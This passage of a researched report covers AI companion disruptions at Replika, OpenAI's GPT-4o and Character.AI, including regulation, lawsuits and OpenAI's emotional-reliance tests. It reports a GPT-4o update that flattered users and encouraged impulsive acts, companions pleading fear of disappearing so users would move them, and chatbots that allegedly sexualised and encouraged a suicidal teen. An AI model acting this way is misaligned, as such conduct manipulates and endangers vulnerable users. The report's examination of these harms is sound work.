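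When the companion turned cold, the option to go back to the earlier version reduced mourning, but only by about a quarter. When the companion had not changed, the same option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. The researchers had expected the option to comfort people who already felt a loss. After seeing the results, they concluded that it instead made people less likely to see the companion as a different being. That explanation still needs to be tested in a new study.

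These experiments show cause and effect, but only for feelings about an imagined event. Most participants in the first one regarded their companion as a friend and did not pay for it, so they may have had less to lose than Replika's subscribers. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a similar pattern in a survey of actual users soon after the removal. Those who perceived a greater change in their companion's identity mourned more and had worse mental health.

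### When the whole app closes

The companion app Soulmate shut down later in 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of its users about the closure in the days before and after it. Most described the loss as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Mike, whose companion was called Anne, said he felt he was "losing the love of my life", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Other users held digital funerals.

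Unlike Replika's users, Soulmate's users knew the end was coming. They could discuss it with their companions, and most saved the persona to recreate it on another platform. Banks's study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that advance notice reduced their grief. Banks argues that designers should plan for such losses.

Grief of this kind is not a psychiatric diagnosis. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* finds that the available evidence does not establish dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* treats distress at a sudden withdrawal as possibly an expected response and a matter for consumer protection. On that view, a user with no disorder could still have a legitimate complaint against an operator.

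### The €5 million fine

The Garante finished its investigation two years after the first order. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) finds that Luka had breached three sets of duties as of 2 February 2023.

The first requirement was to identify a legal basis for each use of personal data. Luka's privacy policy mentioned contract and consent without linking them to particular uses, and gave no basis for using data to develop its language model. The second was to inform users properly. The policy was only in English, did not say how long Luka kept data and did not make clear that the service was for adults. It also gave a misleading impression of data transfers to the United States. The third was to build protection for children into the service, but Luka had no working age check.

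Luka said it had employees in the Netherlands who took part in decisions about data. If Luka had proved that this amounted to a European establishment, the Dutch regulator would have led the case. But Luka supplied no company name, address or document to support the claim, so the Garante kept jurisdiction. Luka did not respond to the formal charges in 2024 or ask for a hearing.

By April 2025 Luka had corrected the legal bases, but its new age checks were easy to get around. A child who had lied about their age could later enter their real date of birth in the profile and keep using the app. The 24-hour block on trying another birth date failed if the child browsed in private mode and gave a new email address, even one that did not exist. Software meant to spot minors from their conversations reacted only to unmistakable statements, such as a user saying they were under 18. The Garante gave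 Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the privacy policy.

The decision's findings and orders deal with legal bases, privacy information and age checks, and none of the breaches concerns emotional harm. The decision does mention vulnerable people when it describes the chatbot's replies. The 2023 order had also cited the stricter rules on sensitive data, which cover health and sex life and seem especially relevant to a companion app. Luka answered that users consent to the use of such information by volunteering it. The final list of breaches does not include those rules.

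In its announcement *AI*, of 19 May 2025, Garante privacy gave the amount of the fine and said it had opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. It also noted that an appeal was pending, and no ruling appears to have followed. The public version of the decision omits the passages on the fine while the appeal continues, so outsiders cannot see how the authority calculated it. The fine, none of which goes to users, equals between two and three months of Replika's reported revenue in early 2023.

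### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2025 three American advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka. Encode explained that their complaint relied on the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It concerned how Luka created and exploited attachment, which the Italian fine had not addressed.

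Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) sets out allegations that Luka's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and used testimonials from people who did not exist, some with real people's social media handles attached. The groups also alleged that several advertisements were aimed at teenagers, although the app was officially for adults, and argued that Replika's humanlike design deceived users into unhealthy attachments.

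*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) describes a further allegation that Replika sent users a blurred "romantic" image and asked them to pay for a subscription when they tapped on it. It also allegedly prompted users to upgrade at especially emotional or sexual moments in a conversation. The allegation of false testimonials would be easier to prove, because investigators can check whether a person exists. To show that a design deceives people who know they are talking to software, investigators would need evidence of what those users believed and how the design affected them.

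Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier told the Washington Post that no company could account for everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had improved greatly.

The FTC has apparently taken no public action against Luka. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to provide information about AI companions. In its cover letter (2025), the FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. In 2026 Replika's website still opened with the slogan about a companion who cares, according to Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026).

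### What Luka could have done differently

The case for Italy's intervention is strong. Replika had sexual content and no effective way to keep children out, and Luka added an age gate to every registration page and rewrote its privacy policy only because of an order. Adults' attachment to their companions did not justify leaving children at risk during the two-year investigation.

The users' complaint is compatible with all of this because it concerns how Luka made the change. The company had no deadline outside Italy. It could have suspended sexual content only for users who had not proved they were adults, and refunded people who no longer wanted the product. Advance notice is harder to justify when a feature endangers children, since the danger continues until the change takes effect. But Luka could have explained the change on the day it happened without putting any child at risk.

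The Garante did not ask for any of this. Its six conditions for reopening covered privacy information, age checks, data rights and the reporting of inappropriate content, and none dealt with users who had lost a companion. No law written for AI companions existed at the time, though China has since adopted a rule on how operators must end such a service. The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content, a general consumer law, requires a trader to give reasonable notice of a change that makes a service significantly worse, and lets the customer cancel. No authority appears to have used it against Luka, and a right to cancel would have been of little use to someone who wanted the old companion back.

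## ChatGPT: model changes, safety rerouting and attached users

OpenAI knew about attachment to AI companions before it released ChatGPT, because Replika once ran on its language model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI's safety and policy researchers looked into the app in 2020. Steven Adler, one of those researchers, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some employees thought it was too risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

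Four years later, OpenAI faced the same argument about ChatGPT. Its disputes with attached users centred on GPT-4o, the default model for most people in early 2025.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

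*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Williams and colleagues had simulated this kind of failure the year before, but their model singled out vulnerable users, while OpenAI describes one that flattered users in general.

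The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the favourable signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

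Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe those favourable signals more clearly. Four employees said that users of the chosen version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

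These employees are all anonymous. OpenAI's post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures but does not mention return rates. On the record, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said OpenAI had tracked how often people used it since early 2023, and a spokesperson said the company watches whether users return because that shows the product is useful. The post-mortem establishes that OpenAI put favourable user data ahead of its testers' doubts, but the claim that daily return rates were an important part of those data depends on what the anonymous employees said.

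OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, although chief executive Sam Altman posted on release day that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users could only complain, and their complaints worked within three days. OpenAI promised to announce even small updates in future, explain their known limitations, test for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when user data looked good.

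The rollback restored a version from late March but did not remove the problem. Altman soon conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, and families later sued OpenAI over deaths they say the model contributed to.

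### GPT-4o's replacement and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. It presented GPT-5 partly as a safety improvement, saying the model was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study of people with AI companions, reports that users had little warning before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. After users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

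Free users who wanted GPT-4o back had to subscribe, so their attachment to the model gave them a reason to pay, whether or not OpenAI intended that. Luka had likewise restored Replika's erotic role-play to existing customers after protests.

The complaints also became a business problem for OpenAI. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and by late November users could give ChatGPT a "friendly" personality. The timing suggests commercial pressure but does not prove that the target caused the change.

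### Safety rerouting

Subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get a reply from it. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company was rerouting sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. There is a good safety argument for this. OpenAI had acknowledged that its guardrails could weaken over long conversations, and a person in crisis might have picked the model least able to help. Rerouting let the company intervene in sensitive conversations without removing GPT-4o for everyone else.

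Rerouting could change the companion's manner mid-conversation, often when an attached user was most upset. OpenAI's October announcement mentions rerouting in half a sentence, in a list with crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. It does not explain what triggers the switch or offer a way to decline it. Users could avoid certain subjects, put up with the interruptions or move to another service.

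### Retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Users of the less loved GPT-5 models had received three months' notice, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered what its admirers had asked for. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be 400,000 people. The share was low partly because free users could not select GPT-4o.

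OpenAI suggested that people choose the friendly style or turn up the settings for warmth and enthusiasm. GPT-4o also remained available through OpenAI's programming interface, which mainly helps people with some technical skill. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI had improved in response to GPT-4o's users, soon had to switch again. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives GPT-5.1's retirement date as 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o's.

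### The adult mode

In October 2025 Altman also announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, reversing the ban that followed the split with Replika. The stated principle was to treat adults like adults. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing, but it announced the feature before getting their answer.

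The council's meeting with OpenAI's executives in January 2026 became heated. One adviser warned that the company might be building a "sexy suicide coach", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) records another worry, that age checks would fail and let in large numbers of minors.

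OpenAI's public reasons for holding back ChatGPT's explicit chat mode changed within three weeks. In early March, a spokesperson said the company was delaying the mode to work on higher priorities, such as intelligence and personalisation, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). In late March, OpenAI shelved it indefinitely and said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

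The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports opposition inside and outside the company. TechSpot links the decision to shelve the feature to investors' fear of legal trouble and OpenAI's turn towards business customers. Safety concerns and commercial interest were both reasons to shelve it, so the decision does not show which OpenAI would favour if they conflicted.

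The mode never launched, so no one lost a companion, but users who had waited five months for it had no recourse. In August 2026 OpenAI still used a filter to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users.

### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people. It estimated that 0.03% of messages showed the same attachment. OpenAI looked for signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This is closer to emotional dependence than to attachment, so someone who loves a companion but also has a full social life might not be counted.

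OpenAI made the estimates itself, using definitions that outside clinicians reviewed. It warned that the estimates could change materially and that its detection produces false alarms. False alarms matter here because the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are dependent, and a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of whom are not dependent. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 0.15% estimate is too high or too low.

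The estimate also omits how users fared, how long their attachment lasted, how old they were and which model they used. OpenAI said an update that month had cut replies that fell short of its emotional-reliance standards by about 80%, but did not give the starting rate. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Experts agreed on 71–77% of ratings across the clinical reviews, so they partly disagree about what counts as a good reply.

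### Tests in the system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, which describes safety tests, with each major model. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the company's first score for emotional reliance. A language model judged whether replies to a set of hard conversations broke OpenAI's policy against encouraging unhealthy dependence, and the score is the share of replies that did not.

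By May 2026 OpenAI had added a harder test, described in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Software simulates a user whose messages change in response to the chatbot's replies, and the test scores every reply, not just the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses this test again and adds separate scores for users under 18.

| Test | Model | Share of replies within policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard conversations, October 2025 | GPT-5, August version | 0.507 |
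| | GPT-5, October version | 0.976 |
| Simulated users, May 2026 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.976 |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.992 |
| | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.995 |
| | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.963 |
| Simulated users, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 |
| Under-18 test, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.937 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.921 |
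| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.927 |

The scores can be compared only within one test on one date. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, scored 0.995 in May and 0.987 in August. The scores are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI builds the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version of GPT-5 was therefore almost bound to do poorly.

Small differences can still matter in long conversations. At a score of 0.989, about one in 100 replies to a simulated user breaks the policy, and at 0.961, about four do. OpenAI considers the 2026 declines in emotional reliance scores statistically insignificant and says it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the models on real users.

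After the April update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational than its predecessor, tested that promise. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, both in the hard conversations and in early trials with users. OpenAI released it anyway. The trial result was statistically weak and the model still did better than the August version, so this was not a repeat of April. But the promise has limited force because OpenAI alone decides how large a problem must be to block a release.

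The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that such tests measure only whether a model broke OpenAI's own policy. A reply that abruptly turned away a grieving user would presumably pass. OpenAI also runs the simulated conversations on the model without its surrounding safeguards, so the scores do not show how well rerouting works or how users experience it.

OpenAI's rules have become more explicit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage users of any age to form relationships with it that are exclusive or create dependence. OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18.

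### The Toronto study

Lee and colleagues began studying the users affected by these decisions after seeing the backlash against GPT-5. They collected their data between October and December 2025. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 75,000 members, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13.

None of the 13 interviewees had set out to start a romance with a chatbot. Some had begun with job applications or work advice, others with writing and role-play. Their relationships had lasted about ten months on average. Six described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, often giving this as a reason the relationship suited them. Five said they had a human partner. Interviewees credited their companions with helping them regulate their emotions, work through trauma or feel less lonely.

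To measure the effect of GPT-5, the researchers scored the words in each day's posts for pleasantness and for a sense of control, then compared the trends before and after its release on 7 August. Tone changed little on the release date itself, but both trends then reversed. Pleasantness had been rising by 0.00017 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00033 a day. The sense of control had been rising by 0.00004 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00015 a day. Over 100 days, the decline in pleasantness adds up to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but covers every kind of conversation in the forum.

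The topics people discussed changed more clearly. Posts about model changes increased sharply, while people shared fewer pictures and creative prompts. Threads about safety rerouting had the most negative language of any topic the researchers identified.

The time series is weaker evidence about GPT-5 itself. It has no comparison group, and rerouting, new guardrails and growing press attention all came in the later period. The sample may also have changed over time. The researchers could retrieve up to 1,000 of the highest-rated Reddit posts and 1,000 of the newest, and they added other posts by the same users. The earlier data may therefore contain a larger share of popular posts, which may well be happier.

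Survey respondents rated themselves as the strongest influence on their relationship, followed by the companion, the company, the online community and their social circle. Lee and colleagues conclude from this and the interviews that platform changes disrupted relationships more than the judgement of friends, family or the public did. The interviews support that conclusion, but the survey measured influence rather than disruption, and the published significance tests do not compare the company with the social circle.

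Interviewees and respondents said guardrails changed how their companion talked and took away a place where they felt safe. One felt mocked for "oversharing". Several believed the guardrails were meant to protect OpenAI from liability. Yet the changes rarely ended a relationship. Some people tried to restore the behaviour OpenAI had restricted, and others moved their companion to a rival such as Claude, Grok or Gemini.

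Some companions produced messages about panic or a fear of disappearing, which read like pleas for the move. Lee and colleagues think these messages probably spurred the companions' human partners to act, which fits De Freitas's theory that simulated distress triggers an urge to give care. ChatGPT produced such messages although OpenAI had never sold it as a companion.

Some respondents did not miss GPT-4o. One found GPT-5 "not overblown which is far better", and another was glad that a companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Evidently, at least some users can sustain a relationship with a less flattering model too.

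The study gives good evidence of how committed users experienced the changes, but it cannot show what share of all attached users stayed, left or felt relieved. The researchers recruited mainly from communities devoted to AI companions, where people who had quit after an update would be scarce. They received 502 survey responses, discarded most as spam or low quality, and were left with 43 participants. Of these, 79% were women and 93% had used ChatGPT for the relationship.

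### Whether the guardrails were worth the distress

OpenAI was trying to prevent serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, but they would justify caution even if it had caused only a few.

Outside tests also suggest that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found it better at detecting mental health problems and giving suitable advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges, and an MIT group found that it responded less well when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These weaknesses matter most for attached users, whose risks build slowly. OpenAI has since developed summaries that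 help ChatGPT recognise danger over time, but they cover self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance.

Lee and colleagues question whether restricting companionship is the best response, since users said they would work around the restrictions. But a guardrail can succeed by stopping one dangerous reply, even if the relationship continues. It would be more troubling if restrictions drove users to other chatbots. Some interviewees liked Grok for its relative lack of guardrails, and no one appears to have measured whether people who switched ended up safer.

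OpenAI's decisions also differed in urgency. In April, it had to withdraw a model at once because the model was encouraging impulsive acts, and advance notice would have prolonged the danger. In January 2026, OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by citing low use and better alternatives, without mentioning any danger, so it could have given GPT-4o's users the same three months it gave users of GPT-5.

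## Character.AI: wrongful-death suits, settlement and bankruptcy sale

Character.AI had to defend its design in court sooner than OpenAI, which changed and withdrew GPT-4o without first having to justify itself to a judge. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She describes the case as the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide. The case led to one important ruling and a settlement but never reached trial. The court dismissed it in October 2026, the same month Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and asked permission to auction its assets, which include its users' chat histories.

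### What Garcia alleged

According to the suit, Sewell fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots on the platform drew him into sexual role-play, posed as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, the platform neither directed him to a person who could help nor alerted an adult. On his last night, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it encouraged him to do so.

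Garcia blames the product's design as well as individual messages. She lists humanlike mannerisms, constant validation, encouragement of long conversations, a detailed memory of what children disclosed, and possessive behavior that distanced them from real people. Some of these features make any AI companion easy to become attached to. She also faults the app for having no crisis protocol, although the company marketed it as safe from the age of 12.

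She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher of the same surname). She also sued Google, where the founders had worked on the underlying technology.

The suit gave Garcia's lawyers access to messages that Sewell wrote in the minutes before his death. Garcia herself could not read them, because Character Technologies claimed them as confidential trade secrets. She asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data.

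### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit, mainly on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits when courts can award damages for harm caused by speech. The company compared its chatbots to music, games and online forums, and relied on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this argument spared the company from saying who was speaking.

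In her ruling of 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. But users have a right to receive speech only if the chatbot's output is speech.

Conway thought the output itself had to be expressive, and that its resemblance to games or other protected media did not settle the question. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, she drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case. On this reasoning, AI-generated content may not reflect any person's intention to express something. Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", so she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage".

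Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. Goldman argues that Conway could reasonably have asked whose speech it was, but not whether it was speech. Barrett's remarks were also hypothetical and bind no court. Goldman adds that Conway did not discuss an Illinois ruling that had rejected, partly on First Amendment grounds, claims that the game platform Roblox addicted its users.

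In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that leaving chatbot output unprotected would let governments restrict chatbots based on the viewpoints they express. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, replied that a chatbot's output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts.

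Bergman's argument is strongest for a sentence that nobody wrote or approved. It is weaker for a character's persona, which a user wrote, and for the company's choices about tone and subject matter. A commercial motive would not be enough to rule out free-speech protection. Chai's reward model picked the reply most likely to keep a user talking, but a newspaper editor who picks headlines to attract readers is still protected.

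Character.AI asked for permission to appeal immediately, because a defendant who loses this kind of motion normally has to wait. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case settled before any appeals court decided the question.

### Design defects and ideas

Garcia's product liability claim depended on whether the app counted as a product. In a strict liability claim, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts developed the rule for physical goods and have generally refused to extend it to words or ideas, so a publisher, for example, is not strictly liable for a dangerous idea in a book.

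Conway treated the app as a product where the claim arose from defects in its design, but not where it arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". The defects she cited included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her answer to the objection that conversations, not menus or sign-up pages, had harmed Sewell. She reasoned that those conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

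Goldman calls the distinction "nonsensical", arguing that nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what its characters say. Goldman also argues that design is a form of expression, and that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the government may not require them. The Supreme Court weakened this last argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites.

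The distinction between design and expression is easier to apply to some features than others. A court can decide whether an app should have checked ages or offered a crisis protocol without judging the merit of any character's words. The distinction is much harder to apply to the features that set companions apart. Sycophancy and pleas not to leave are products of training, which looks like design, but they appear only in what the chatbot tells people. A company that trained its model to produce such pleas would argue that they were expression, while an injured user would argue that the training objective was the defect.

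### Why Google stayed in the case

Google did not run Character.AI, but Conway allowed two theories of its liability to proceed.

The first theory was that Google made a component of the app. Garcia alleged that engineers invented and first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property, helped integrate its models into the app and provided computing services. She also alleged that the integrated model made the app defective. If all of this was true, a jury could hold Google liable as a component maker.

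The second theory was that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute a defective product. Conway based the knowledge element on concerns that Google employees had raised before the founders left, including that users might read too much meaning into a model's words, and the assistance element on Google's computing services. The Supreme Court had earlier refused to hold Twitter responsible for terrorists who used the ordinary service it offered to the public. Conway considered Google's position different because Google had tailored its services to Character.AI.

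Goldman warns that the component theory could make any company that licenses a language model strictly liable for what its customers build. Such companies might then refuse to license their models at all, which would concentrate the industry further. But Garcia alleged much more involvement than a licence, and a court could require that much before holding a supplier liable.

The evidence that Google knew of a defect in Character.AI's later product was weaker, because a 2021 warning about chatbots in general does not prove it. Google might also have shown that one of the companies had dealt with the concern, but Conway could not consider such evidence yet.

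### The other claims, and what the ruling left open

Most of Garcia's other claims survived as well.

| Claim | Conway's ruling | Goldman's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Proceeds: releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control | The facts may look different once both sides present evidence |
| Failure to warn | Proceeds: Garcia says she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers | It is unclear whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning |
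| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sex with minors online | Proceeds: neither side had argued properly whether text conversations count | The claim also raises questions of intent and free speech |
| Deceptive trade practices | Proceeds: characters claimed to be real people or carried labels such as "Therapist" | This looks more like play than marketing |
| Unjust enrichment | Proceeds: the company took Sewell's fees and used his data | Almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to improve its products |
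| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed: the conduct was not outrageous enough, and was directed at Sewell rather than his mother | The ruling should have explained why the conduct was not outrageous |

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not find that Character.AI was defective, that it caused Sewell's death or that Google knew of a defect. The defendants could have raised all of these points again at summary judgment, when a judge decides from the evidence whether a jury needs to hear the case. In September 2025, the founders were still arguing that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

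The ruling doesn't bind other courts, although lawyers can cite it as an example. It let Garcia demand documents and testimony from the defendants. It also showed other families that such a suit could survive a motion to dismiss, and gave the companies a reason to settle.

### Settlement without a trial

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. *When Chatbots Talk* (midwesterncitizen) describes the Garcia settlement as part of a package with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The parties do not appear to have published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much each company paid or whether either promised to change its products.

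The families had good reasons to settle. A trial would have exposed their children's most private messages, and the defendants could have appealed any verdict against them on the grounds of the unsettled speech question. Character.AI's finances were also failing, so a family that won a verdict in 2027 might have been able to collect only from Google and the founders.

But a trial could have answered questions that matter to every user of the platform. A jury would have had to decide whether Sewell would have died if the app had been designed differently. Both sides would probably have called experts on this question and asked employees what the company measured, what it knew about children on the platform and which safeguards it had rejected. Randomised experiments cannot supply this kind of evidence. The settlement may have compensated the families, but the public did not learn from it what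 went wrong.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made most of its safety changes while it faced legal pressure. On the day Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases, a model less likely to give minors suggestive content, clearer disclaimers and a notice after an hour of use. In December 2024 it limited minors to characters that its staff had reviewed. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary that showed how long their child had used the app and which characters the child had talked to, but not what was discussed. A child could get around this by changing the email address on the account.

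On 29 October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November and limit their chat time until then. Minors could still use other features, such as Stories, where they set up a scene between characters.

This gave teenagers attached to a character about four weeks' notice that the relationship would end. Luka gave Replika's users no notice, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days. Four weeks is a reasonable compromise if the danger builds slowly, but it left children exposed for another month to a product the company had decided they should not use. No one appears to have published a study of how those teenagers fared or how many moved to another app.

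The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) disputes that the ban worked. It alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, despite the company's new age checks, and that Stories still depicted explicit relationships and violence. The state also objects that the company adopted the ban voluntarily and could reverse it at any time.

### Kentucky's suit

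Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders, but not Google, on 8 January 2026, the same week news of the settlements broke. The state wants a court to order changes to the product, fine the defendants and make them give up their profits.

Kentucky can win its consumer protection suit by showing that the company misled the public about safety or treated children unfairly. Unlike the plaintiff in a wrongful-death suit, it does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. The state quotes Shazeer's prediction in January 2023 that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed", and the company's statements that it put safety first. It contrasts these with what it alleges the company left out, including that characters would claim to be real, encourage isolation and have sexual conversations with minors.

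Kentucky's allegations about data go beyond Garcia's. The state alleges that the company had no effective way to keep out children under 13 or get their parents' consent, and that its humanlike characters led these children to reveal their feelings and details of their health. The company then allegedly used what the children wrote, along with data on how they behaved in the app, to improve its language model and earn subscription revenue. Kentucky calls this deceptive because, it says, the company concealed it.

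Kentucky's complaint is weaker on whether the founders knew the risks. As evidence, the state cites a controversy at Google in June 2022, when an engineer claimed that a chatbot called LaMDA was sentient. The state alleges that the founders left Google after this and immediately started Character Technologies, but elsewhere in the complaint it dates the company to 2021.

Kentucky seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the penalty would be $20 million, but courts can count violations in different ways.

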